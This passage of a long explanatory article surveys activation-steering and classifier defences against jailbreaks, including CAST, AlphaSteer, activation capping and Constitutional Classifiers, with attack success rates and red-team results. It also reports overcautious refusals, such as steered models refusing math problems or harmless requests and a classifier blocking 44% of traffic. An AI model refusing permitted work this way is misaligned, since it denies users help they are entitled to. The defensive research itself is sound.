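where $p_0$ is the original model without steering, $p_v$ is the model in training with the vector $v$ added, $V$ is a collection of vectors and $x$ is an ordinary question. A training step works as follows:

1. The program picks a concept such as crime or anger. It builds a vector from five to ten pairs of sentences, one about that concept and one about something harmless such as tennis.
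2. It multiplies the vector by a random strength, positive or negative.
3. It adds the result to the hidden states while the model reads a batch of ordinary questions.
4. It adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce the divergence.

The program adds no vector on one step in eight, which helps the model keep its quality when nobody steers it. The whole process took about 12 hours on one GPU.

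If the training worked too well, the refusal vector would stop working altogether. The team found that the vector still worked on attacks, and suggested this is because attacks differ from the ordinary questions used in training.

At a steering strength of −0.75, 74% of the second set of attacks succeeded against both the original and the retrained model, but the retrained model scored 5.17 on MT-Bench, compared with 4.67 for the original. Retraining only partly fixed the loss, since steering still lowered the retrained model's score by about 1.5 points from 6.63. At −0.5, steering lowered its score by only 0.2 points, but 88% of those attacks still succeeded.

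Light retraining on good and bad replies did better for this one purpose. It gave the same MT-Bench score as KL-then-steer at −0.5, with fewer successful attacks in both sets, and took 50 minutes. But one round of KL-then-steer training can serve several vectors. When the team steered the same KL-then-steer model against sycophancy at a strength of −1, the model followed the user's suggestion 35% of the time, compared with 41% for the original model under the same steering. Its accuracy was 41%, compared with 37% for the original, and its MT-Bench score barely changed, at 6.61.

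The paper's abstract reports that the best method prevents 44% of attacks, and its conclusion attributes this to KL-then-steer combined with the light retraining. In the main results, that combination reduced the success rate of the first attack set by only a third, from 20.3% to 13.5%. An appendix reports a 48% drop with a smaller version of the retraining, at an MT-Bench score of 6.10. None of the results in the tables is 44%, so a third is the safer figure to quote. All of this evidence comes from the team that developed the method and from a single model.

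### Steering only suspicious requests

Steering only some requests leaves the answers to the rest unchanged. Stickland's team tried two classifiers that judge whether a request looks dangerous, and steered the model only for requests that were flagged. One was a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's hidden state at layer 20. The other was Llama Guard 2, a separate language model that roughly doubles the memory needed.

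The probe classified 80% of MT-Bench requests as safe, and Llama Guard 2 classified all of them as safe. On the first attack set, the probe flagged 67% of requests as unsafe and Llama Guard 2 flagged 70%. Some of the unflagged requests were not clearly harmful, such as requests for fiction about a crime.

| Model and steering at −0.5 | Attack success, first set | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no steering | 20.3% | 6.53 |
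| Original, every request | 19.3% | 6.05 |
| Original, if the probe says unsafe | 19.6% | 6.43 |
| Original, if Llama Guard 2 says unsafe | 20.0% | 6.53 |
| KL-then-steer, no steering | 20.4% | 6.63 |
| KL-then-steer, every request | 17.7% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer, if the probe says unsafe | 19.6% | 6.59 |
| KL-then-steer, if Llama Guard 2 says unsafe | 19.2% | 6.63 |

Llama Guard 2 removed the whole loss on MT-Bench, but it also removed more than half of the safety gain, which shrank from 2.7 percentage points to 1.2 in the KL-then-steer model. Both gains are small because steering at a strength of −0.5 had little effect. A good classifier should allow much stronger steering, since it would steer few ordinary requests. MT-Bench is an easy test for false alarms because few of its questions sound dangerous.

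Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, made the decision with a second vector. Their method, known as CAST, uses a condition vector $c$ to recognise a kind of request and a behaviour vector $v$ to change the response:

$$h' = h + f\left(\text{sim}(h, \text{proj}_c h)\right)\,\alpha v$$

The projection $\text{proj}_c h$ is the part of the hidden state $h$ that lies along the condition vector $c$, and sim is the cosine of the angle between that part and $h$. The function $f$ is 1 if the similarity passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4) and the condition vector points along (1, 0). The projection is (3, 0), and since the hidden state has length 5, the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. The refusal vector is therefore applied for the rest of the reply if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7.

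To build a condition vector for harmful requests, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction. They took the direction along which the hidden states of the combined set varied most, then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the two groups. Developers can combine conditions, for instance to refuse anything about hate speech or adult content, or anything not about legal advice.

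In one example, a small Qwen model with plain refusal steering declined to name two countries that use the euro. When the steering was conditional, the model answered, but the first name it gave was the European Union, which is not a country.

In *AlphaSteer*, a rival team, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), tested CAST on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and all three scored 0% on both GSM8K and MATH500. They think the condition mistook mathematics problems for malicious prompts and triggered refusals. If so, the loss was extreme over-refusal, and the models could still do arithmetic. The mistake may have arisen because the condition was learned from harmful requests and everyday instructions, and mathematics problems resemble neither. Lee and colleagues might have caught the problem with their own tuning, but the same failure in three models shows how much CAST depends on its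 threshold.

### Leaving ordinary hidden states alone

Sheng and colleagues wanted to avoid an on-off decision. Their method, AlphaSteer, computes a different push for each hidden state by multiplying it by a matrix $\Delta$:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

The matrix should turn ordinary hidden states into roughly zero and harmful ones into roughly the refusal vector $r$. The number $\lambda$ is the steering strength.

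Imagine hidden states with three numbers. Ordinary requests give states such as (2, 3, 0) and (1, 5, 0), and a harmful request gives (2, 1, 4). The refusal vector is (4, −1, 0). Since ordinary requests never use the third number, the matrix can look at that number alone, divide it by 4 and multiply the refusal vector by the result:

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & -\tfrac14 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

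For both ordinary requests, $\Delta h$ is zero, so steering changes nothing however large $\lambda$ is. For the harmful request, $\Delta h$ is (4, −1, 0), the full refusal vector. For an unusual but harmless request with a state of (2, 3, 0.4), $\Delta h$ would be a tenth of that vector.

Mathematicians call the set of directions that ordinary states never use their null space. In a real model, ordinary prompts use almost every direction a little. The team therefore finds the directions that a large sample of ordinary prompts uses least, treats them as unused, and builds a matrix $P$ that keeps only those directions. It then sets $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$ and looks for the $\tilde\Delta$ that minimises

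$$\lVert \tilde\Delta P H_m - R \rVert + \gamma \lVert \tilde\Delta P \rVert$$

Each column of $H_m$ is the hidden state of a harmful prompt, and each column of $R$ is the refusal vector. The first term makes harmful states produce that vector, and the second keeps the matrix small to avoid overfitting the examples. The projection resembles the one used to filter safety gradients, except that it protects hidden states while the model runs, rather than weights during training.

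The team tested seven kinds of attack on 100 harmful questions and measured how often each model answered XSTest's safe requests:

| Model and method | Attack success rate | Safe XSTest requests answered | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 52% | 92.4% | 45% | 81% |
| Plain refusal vector | 0% | 4.0% | 37% | 65% |
| CAST | 19% | 90.0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 8% | 91.2% | 46% | 84% |
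| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 79% | 97.2% | 67% | 96% |
| Plain refusal vector | 0% | 71.6% | 2% | 1% |
| CAST | 33% | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 3% | 95.6% | 65% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B, none | 75% | 82.0% | 44% | 79% |
| Plain refusal vector | 1% | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| CAST | 27% | 76.4% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 2% | 79.2% | 43% | 79% |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all of the plain vector's safety gain. Its arithmetic scores stayed within three points of the unsteered model's, and over-refusal rose by less than three points. On AlpacaEval, where a grader compares each reply with the unsteered model's, the steered model won about 48% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss. The mathematics scores are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions per test. Differences of two or three points on these tests therefore mean little.

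These are the best results for a refusal vector in any of the steering studies, but the method's inventors ran the tests. Methods can do worse when a competing team tests them. In the same tests, circuit breakers lowered Llama's GSM8K score from 81% to 48% and Qwen's from 96% to 17%, although the team behind circuit breakers had reported losses of less than 1% on its own benchmarks. Sheng and colleagues also say they don't know whether AlphaSteer works on larger models or on reasoning models. AlphaSteer protects the model's abilities only on the kinds of text in its sample of ordinary prompts, so a developer would have to include every kind of work the model is meant to do.

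### Steering only some tokens

Steering can also be adjusted separately for each token. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They told the model in its system prompt to hide its mistakes or be dismissive towards people in distress, and used steering to restore honesty or compassion.

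They first trained a classifier to separate the hidden states of honest and dishonest answers. It supplied a direction $\hat v$ of length 1 and a boundary $m$. A token's position $\rho$ along that direction shows which side of the boundary it is on. The team then compared three rules:

- Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token.
- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) leaves tokens above the boundary alone and moves every token below it to a fixed target $s$, so $h' = h + (s - \rho)\hat v$.
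- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) also acts only below the boundary, but moves each token in proportion to its distance from it, so $h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\hat v$.

If the boundary is at 1, the target is 5 and $\alpha$ is 1, StTP moves a clearly dishonest token at −1 by 6 and StMP moves it by 4. StTP moves a neutral token at 0.9 by 4.1, while StMP moves it by only 0.2. StTP can therefore do a lot of damage if ordinary text falls just below the boundary.

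This happened with honesty. The scores for honesty and compassion run from 0 to 100, and a language model assigned them.

| Steering on Llama 3.3 70B | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Uniform | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| StTP | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| StMP | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

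Llama lost 16 points on MMLU under honesty steering with StTP and about 3 with StMP. Herbster and colleagues found that exam questions and other neutral text often fell near or below Llama's honesty boundary, so StTP pushed them all the way to its target. Neutral text did not cause this problem on Qwen3.6-27B, which lost only about 0.6 points with StTP.

StMP kept the most capability partly because it changed behaviour less. It restored 38 points of honesty, compared with 53 for StTP. The team tried no higher strength for StMP, so nobody knows how much MMLU accuracy it would lose at equal honesty. The trade-off looks better for compassion, where StMP kept nearly all the gain and lost almost no capability.

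The two selective rules also worked on toxicity, which the team had not used while developing them. On AlpacaEval, across all the steering strengths tried, StTP won 44 to 51% of comparisons with the unsteered model and StMP won 49 to 53%. Uniform steering's win rate fell to 6% at the strength that restored polite behaviour, though the team measured win rate and politeness at slightly different layers. Only Herbster and colleagues have reported results for StTP and StMP.

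### Capping activations

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a gentler rule of the same kind. Chat models normally answer as a helpful assistant but can slip into other characters, especially when a user asks them to role-play. The Assistant Axis is the direction $v$ from the average hidden state for many such characters to the average for the default assistant.

Activation capping sets a minimum $\tau$ for a hidden state's position along this axis:

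$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the minimum is 3 and the hidden state is at 1, the formula moves the hidden state up by 2, to 3. If the hidden state is at 5, the formula leaves it unchanged. This is the same as StMP with $\alpha = 0.5$, which moves a token only as far as the boundary.

The researchers set the minimum at the 25th percentile of positions recorded while the models played the assistant and other characters. They applied the cap to eight layers of Qwen 3 32B and sixteen of Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 attacks that asked the models to adopt a harmful character, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. It did not lower overall performance on four tests: IFEval, GSM8K, a harder version of MMLU, and EQ-Bench, which measures emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly raised a few scores.

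The team picked the best settings after seeing these scores, so there might be a small loss on new questions. Many attacks also still work. They succeeded 65 to 89% of the time without capping, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would leave roughly 26 to 35% succeeding.

An outside study suggests that capping may affect ordinary text in languages other than English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) measured where Qwen3-32B's default state lies along the English axis in 31 languages. It was above the minimum that capping enforces only in English. In the other 30 languages, capping would change the model's normal state even if nobody had asked it to play a role, and the push would be largest in languages with little text on the web. The study did not measure capability, so this extra push may be harmless. The four tests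 behind the original result can't settle this unless someone repeats them in those languages. Yoo and colleagues suggest setting a separate minimum for each language.

### Finding a vector with fewer side effects

The selective rules limit where a vector acts. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, tried to improve the vector itself by first measuring what steering does. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with it made the model write the digits of years.

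Their method, SAE-targeted steering, works backwards from such effects. The researchers steered the model with each of 50,000 directions, let it write short texts, and used a sparse autoencoder to record which features became more or less active in those texts. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the effects $\hat y$ of any steering vector $x$:

$$\hat y = xM + b$$

Column $M_j$ shows which directions increase feature $j$, and $b$ contains the effects that steering tends to have whatever the direction. To target feature $j$, they used

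$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert}$$

The first part pushes towards the wanted feature. The second subtracts the direction that produces the general side effects.

The study tested nine topics, including weddings, anger and London. A language model rated each text from 0 to 1 for topic and for coherence, and the score was the product of the two ratings. At each method's best strength, the average score was 0.36 for targeted steering, 0.22 for vectors made from averages and 0.13 for single features. The largest gap was on London, where targeted steering scored 0.54 and the other methods scored close to 0. Vectors made from averages did slightly better than targeted steering on two topics.

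This is good evidence that measuring a vector's effects helps to find a cleaner one. It is weak evidence about general capability, because the texts were only 32 tokens long and Chalnev and colleagues ran no exams or arithmetic tests. Strong steering still did damage, and a model steered hard towards London wrote only about the city's fashion shows and art exhibitions. The study used only base models, so this vector, like the other improved ones, still needs independent testing on instruction-tuned models.

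### Steering during training

A model's character can change when developers train it further. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how researchers built steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy, malice and a tendency to invent facts. Subtracting these vectors after training reduced the traits but also made the model less capable.

The researchers then tried adding the harmful vector during training, a method they call preventative steering and compare to a vaccine. Suppose a training set contains malicious answers, and a model would have to shift its hidden states by 4 along the "evil" direction to reproduce them. Training would normally change the weights to produce that shift. If the developer adds the 4 from outside, the shift is already present, so training puts little pressure on the weights to change in that direction. The developer removes the vector after training,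 and the model then runs without steering.

The paper reported little or no loss on MMLU. A reader of the summary objected that, in the plots, a steering strength of 1 seemed to lower the score for evil behaviour from about 90% to 50% but also MMLU from about 58% to 50%. That drop in MMLU would be about a quarter of the model's margin over guessing. The caption to the plots makes a weaker claim than the text, saying only that preventative steering preserves capability better than steering afterwards.

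Another reader asked whether the method would harm a model trained on good data. A member of the team replied with a preliminary experiment on correct medical answers, using the evil vector at a strength that would cancel the effect of a harmful dataset. The model scored 72.3 on MMLU, compared with 68.8 after the same training without the vector and 72.4 before any training. It also made no more medical mistakes than the model trained without the vector. This result is reassuring about good data, but it doesn't answer the first objection, which concerned harmful data.

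*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, found a loss that MMLU scores had not shown. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training. Learning so many new facts might make a model more likely to invent others, so they used a vector for invented facts to counter this. They set the strength of each method just high enough to bring invention back to its original level.

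| Method on Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before training | about 6% |
| Training only | 93% |
| Training, then steering the finished model | 37% |
| Training with preventative steering | 79% |

MMLU scores stayed level with preventative steering but dropped substantially when the team steered the finished model. Preventative steering did remove about a sixth of what the model had learned from the new facts, compared with almost two thirds for steering afterwards. MMLU scores could not reflect this loss because the test covers older knowledge. The team calls the loss a minor side effect, which is fair compared with steering afterwards but less so for a developer who trained the model specifically to teach it those facts. All these results come from the same research group.

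### Building control in from the start

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, moved the intervention to the earliest possible point. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model called Mancelle-3B from scratch with a second input for control, separate from the text. The training had three main parts:

1. They cut documents into short segments and used a sparse autoencoder from another model to find which features were active in each. They grouped similar features into 844 units, each with a plain description.
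2. A separate network, the encoder, read some of the active and inactive units for a segment. The main model could use the encoder's output to predict the segment, but the text could not change that output.
3. The main model also learned to predict the units for the next segment, so that it could choose its own settings when nobody was steering it.

The units describe text the model has not yet seen, so using them improves its predictions. Castillo and colleagues also spliced documents together, which made the earlier text less reliable for predicting what came next and the control input more useful. A user steers the finished model by mixing the wanted units into the ones it predicts.

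Mancelle-3B expressed requested concepts about as strongly as prompted Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, but its replies were worse overall. Its main strength was resistance to text attacks. When an attacker searched for text that would remove the concept, it kept 88 to 92% of its concept score, while the prompted models kept 26% and 19%. Attacks that directly changed its internal states weakened its steering about as much as they weakened ordinary steering.

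The capability cost is harder to define here, because there is no Mancelle-3B without the control input. The closest comparison is Pythia-2.8B, which had similar conversation training:

| Test | Mancelle-3B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 35.0% | 38.6% |
| ARC, easy science questions | 55.0% | 59.6% |
| ARC, hard science questions | 42.4% | 41.4% |
| HumanEval, programming | 14.0% | 15.2% |

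The gap on MMLU is about a quarter of Pythia's margin over guessing. Castillo and colleagues attribute it to repeated data, since they trained on the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. That is plausible, but the two models differ in too many ways for these scores to show whether the control input did any harm. The team also trained a 400-million-parameter version alongside an ordinary model of nearly the same size, with the same data and recipe. The version with the control input was much easier to steer and more resistant to attack. Comparing the exam scores of a larger pair matched in the same way would be the best test of whether the control input reduces general capability.

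Labelling the training text took 5 to 10% of the computing budget, and would take about half as much computation as the training if the team used fresh text throughout. *Steerable by Design* appeared only in November 2026, so other teams have had little time to test its method. The method also requires training a new model from scratch, so it can't be used to control an existing one.

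## How is the cost weighed against the gain in reliability?

Researchers have not agreed on how much lost capability a given gain in reliability justifies. Whether an intervention is worthwhile depends on how well it works, how often harmful requests arrive and how bad a harmful reply would be. The gain from steering vectors is often smaller and less certain than early studies suggested. In an example based on Stickland's results, where one request in 100 is harmful, refusal steering is worthwhile only if a harmful reply is at least a thousand times as bad as a degraded ordinary one. Anthropic's classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges without changing the model, stop far more attacks than steering does and affect far fewer ordinary users.

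### How reliable is the gain?

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this with Panickssery's method on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question they measured

$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

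where $y_+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour, $y_-$ is the other answer, and a logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. They measured $m$ at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. A positive slope means that the vector works as intended, and a negative slope means that it has the opposite effect.

Suppose the slope is 2 on half of the questions and −1 on the other half. The average is 0.5, so the vector would look like a success in a study that reports only averages, although it pushes half of the answers the wrong way. On several real datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. Steering can reduce capability on those questions too, with no gain in return.

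Some of the variation came from the layout of the questions. A corrigibility vector worked better when the corrigible answer was labelled B, and a self-awareness vector worked better with A, even though the team had balanced the answer labels when building the vectors. Such a vector may partly encode something other than the behaviour.

The vectors mostly kept working when Tan's team added new instructions to the prompt. Their average effects with and without those instructions correlated at 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Braun and colleagues therefore suggest that developers can, with little effort, test a vector on a small set of contexts before relying on it. But vectors tended to transfer less well when the new instructions changed the unsteered model's behaviour. That is a problem for developers, who often want steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

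Later work confirms that steering is unreliable and identifies some warning signs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tried seven ways of writing the prompts used to build a vector. All seven had a positive effect on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of the one intended. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering is more reliable when the pairs of example texts differ in similar directions, and when the hidden states for the two behaviours form clearly separate groups. A developer can check both in advance and discard a poor vector before it reduces the model's capability.

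The choice of test can also exaggerate the gain. Panickssery's corrigibility vector, for example, worked well on two-option questions. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, asked a steered Llama 2 7B Chat whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. It agreed when the question listed two options, but when the question listed none, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

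They argue that a good test should use open-ended writing, consider the model's probabilities, allow comparisons between behaviours and include the unsteered model as a baseline. Probabilities matter because a single reply can hide a real effect. In one example, a vector for short-sightedness seemed to fail because the model's reply was to wait a year for a better car. But at the deciding word, the steered model put more than half of the probability on short-sighted options such as "immediate", whereas the unsteered model put almost none there.

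Their own test used 50 open-ended prompts per behaviour. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote one continuation that showed the behaviour and one that opposed it, and they measured how steering changed the probability of each. A method called inference-time intervention made truthful continuations more probable and false ones less probable. The corrigibility vector made opposing continuations slightly less probable but did not make corrigible ones more probable, and a sycophancy vector had almost no effect. The short-sightedness vector lowered the probability of both kinds, which looks more like general disruption than control. Llama might never write the sentences that GPT-4 supplied, so the test still does not closely match ordinary use.

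Some methods suit only certain tasks. In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of vector on Llama 2 7B. They built function vectors from the few attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that matter most for a task and added them at one layer. They built in-context vectors from the overall difference between pairs of texts and added them at every layer.

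| Task | No steering | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise a word | 28.8% | 97.1% | 66.5% |
| Continue a negative review positively | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |
| Avoid toxic language | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |

Function vectors were much better at the precise task, but they made the model do worse on the two broad tasks than it did without steering. In-context vectors did well on the broad tasks but made the text much less fluent. The steered model often repeated itself, and the team left the most repetitive texts out of the success rates. They kept a vector's results if they could grade at least 60% of its texts, so a success rate of 86.5% could mean that as few as 52% of all texts succeeded. Writing the example pairs another way made the text more fluent and the steering somewhat weaker.

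*Steering off Course* found that the effectiveness of function vectors and two other methods also varied substantially between models. It tested them on up to 36 models from 14 families, whereas the original studies had used a handful.

### Frontiers, scores and limits

Even with good measurements of gain and loss, a developer has to choose between options that trade one for the other. A Pareto frontier narrows the choice by excluding every option that is worse than some other option on at least one measure and better on none.

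Stickland and colleagues tested 19 combinations of steering, prompting and retraining on both of their attack sets and on MT-Bench. Eight are on the frontier, and the table shows four of those eight along with three options that other combinations beat. The smaller retraining uses the same examples as the light retraining but adds far fewer weights.

| Option for Llama-2-chat-7b | Success, first attack set | Success, second attack set | MT-Bench | On the frontier? |
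|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 | No |
| Steering at −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 | No |
| "Suspicious instruction" prompt | 11.6% | 90% | 3.54 | No |
| KL-then-steer, no steering | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 | Yes |
| KL-then-steer with light retraining, no steering | 16.2% | 82% | 6.57 | Yes |
| Light retraining | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 | Yes |
| Smaller retraining, steering at −0.125 | 7.7% | 72% | 6.01 | Yes |

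The comparison rules out steering the original model at any strength and using either cautious prompt, with or without steering. For each of these, some other option is safer and writes better replies, so a developer can reject them without judging how much safety is worth.

The frontier doesn't determine which of the remaining eight options is best. Moving from the most capable to the safest cuts the success rate of the first attack set from 20.4% to 7.7% but lowers the MT-Bench score by 0.62 points, and developers could reasonably disagree about whether to accept that. It is also uncertain which options belong on the frontier, because MT-Bench has only 80 questions and some options differ by a few hundredths of a point. Adding another measure, such as refusals of harmless requests, could return some of the rejected options to the frontier.

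A single score does choose. Von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, divide the gain by the damage:

$$\text{PNE}(\alpha) = \frac{p(\alpha) - p(0)}{\text{PPL}(\alpha)/\text{PPL}(0)}$$

Let $p(\alpha)$ be the probability that a reply shows the wanted quality at steering strength $\alpha$, and let PPL be the model's perplexity on 128 good conversations written by people. The perplexity-normalized effect size (PNES) is the difference between the highest and lowest values of the ratio of $p(\alpha)$ to PPL across all strengths, positive and negative. To reduce noise, the team estimates PNES from a fitted curve, assuming that the gain follows an S-shape and that the logarithm of perplexity grows with the square of the strength.

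The formula contains a value judgement. Suppose one setting raises the probability of a humorous reply from 0.3 to 0.8 and doubles perplexity, so it scores 0.5/2 = 0.25. A gentler setting that raises the probability to 0.6 and perplexity by 10% scores higher, at 0.3/1.1 = 0.27. If the formula divided by the square root of the perplexity ratio instead, the stronger setting would score higher, at 0.35 against 0.29. No experiment can show which formula is right, because the choice depends on how much someone dislikes clumsy text. AxBench's combined score reflects another judgement, since a zero for concept, relevance or fluency makes the whole score zero.

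PNES also gives equal weight to pushing a model towards a quality and pushing it away. A vector that could only make a model less truthful might therefore score well for truthfulness. And the score depends on what the researcher says the vector is for. Von Rütte and colleagues built one from examples of an assistant behaving appropriately, by refusing toxic requests and helping with the rest. In Mistral 7B, the vector made the model comply more or refuse more regardless of the request. The best setting scored 0.41 for appropriateness and 1.00 for compliance. A developer who aimed for compliance would therefore have rated the vector highly, even though it did not distinguish toxic requests from harmless ones.

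The third way to choose is to fix the largest acceptable loss and take the biggest gain within it. The same team reports the strongest steering that keeps perplexity below 10. Within that limit, the team's best truthfulness vector could move the share of truthful replies in Mistral 7B between 22% and 78%. A limit is easy to state and check, but where to set it is again a judgement. A limit of 10 accepts a perplexity of 9.9 and rejects 10.1, and it doesn't favour results well below 10 over those just under it.

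### When is steering worth it?

In Stickland's experiments, steering Llama-2-chat-7b at −0.75 cut the success rate of the first attack set from 20.3% to 17.6%. If 100 of 10,000 requests were attempts to get harmful output, steering every reply would stop about three harmful replies and degrade 9,900 ordinary ones.

The alternative is to steer only when a classifier flags the request. The team's probe flagged 20% of ordinary requests and 67% of the attack set. Steering only the flagged requests would degrade about 1,980 ordinary replies and stop about two harmful ones. That is about 1,100 degraded replies for each harmful reply stopped, compared with 3,700 for steering everything.

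These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The 100 harmful requests resemble the first attack set, and the ordinary requests resemble MT-Bench.
- Every steered ordinary reply is worse by the average amount, 1.86 points on MT-Bench.
- Steering works equally well on the harmful requests that the probe flags and those it misses.

The last assumption is doubtful. At a strength of −0.5, where the team did test steering with the probe, the original model kept about 70% of the safety gain but the KL-then-steer model kept only 30%. The gain itself is also uncertain. The first attack set has between 900 and 1,800 prompts, going by the team's description, so a drop of 2.7 points has a margin of error of roughly 3 points, or somewhat less because both runs used the same prompts.

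To reach a verdict, a developer has to decide how many degraded ordinary replies are as bad as one harmful reply. Call this number $S$. If a share $h$ of requests is harmful, the classifier flags a share $f_o$ of ordinary requests and $f_h$ of harmful ones, and steering lowers the attack success rate by $d$, then steering the flagged requests is worthwhile when

$$S > \frac{(1-h)\,f_o}{h\,f_h\,d}$$

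Steering everything degrades 7,920 more ordinary replies than using the probe does, and stops less than one additional harmful reply. The table shows the best choice for different shares of harmful requests.

| Harmful share of requests | Don't steer if $S$ is below | Steer flagged requests if $S$ is between | Steer everything if $S$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11,000 | 11,000 and 90,000 | 90,000 |
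| 1% | 1,100 | 1,100 and 8,900 | 8,900 |
| 10% | 100 | 100 and 810 | 810 |
| 50% | 11 | 11 and 90 | 90 |

Whether a given vector is worth using on a given model depends on the product. If the worst likely outcome is an offensive joke, $S$ might be 20, and steering makes sense only when about half of the requests are harmful. If a harmful reply could help someone commit a serious crime, $S$ might be 5,000. The developer should then leave the model unsteered when 0.1% of requests are harmful, steer only the flagged requests at 1%, and steer every request at 10%.

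The thresholds also depend on the kind of attack. On the second attack set, the same steering lowered the success rate by 18 points instead of 2.7. If all the harmful requests were of that kind and the probe caught them equally often, every threshold in the table would fall by 85%.

A better classifier changes the result even more. Llama Guard 2 flagged none of the 80 MT-Bench requests, so steering only what it flags would have degraded none of those replies. However, zero false alarms in a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%, which would mean up to about 370 degraded replies in this example.

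Both kinds of steering also look poor next to the safest option on the frontier, which combines the smaller retraining with a little steering. Compared with no intervention, that option makes about 13 more of the 100 attacks fail and lowers the average MT-Bench score of ordinary replies by 0.52 points. It loses about 410 points per harmful reply stopped, compared with 2,000 for the probe and 6,800 for steering everything.

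If a harmful reply could be catastrophic, steering everything is the best choice under the formula, but about 18 of the 100 attacks would still succeed. Stickland and colleagues say their methods are not appropriate where avoiding failure is crucial. A developer in that position needs a different safeguard, even if steering is better than nothing.

### A safeguard with published costs

Anthropic has published the drawbacks of such a safeguard. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two other language models to check the user's request and the reply, leaving the main model unchanged. If either looks dangerous, the system blocks the exchange. The team wrote a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used language models to turn it into training examples.

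The first version put safety ahead of everything else. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and none found a single method that got all ten forbidden questions answered. But it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate the team called impractical.

"Constitutional Classifiers" tuned an improved version of its classifiers, aimed at chemical weapons, to catch as many attacks as possible within fixed limits on added refusals. The limits were 0.5 percentage points on a set of real conversations and 5 points on a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. On automated tests, the success rate of attacks fell from 86% to below 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers added 19 refusals, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and they required 23.7% more computation. The increase in refusals was more noticeable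 on chemistry questions.

The best figures for resistance to attack and for refusals come from different versions of the system. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking a version that refused 44% of traffic. The 0.38-point increase in refusals comes from another version, which was tested only against automated attacks.

*Constitutional Classifiers* described the costs of the improved version of its classifiers as compatible with deployment. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the first paper, said those same costs had limited that version's viability. The newer production system starts with a probe that reads the main model's hidden states, which adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier for a second check.

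This kind of selectivity saves a lot of computation. A reader of *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, calculated that using four times the computation on 10% of requests, and the normal amount on the rest, raises the total by only 30%.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

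| System | Added computation, relative to the previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

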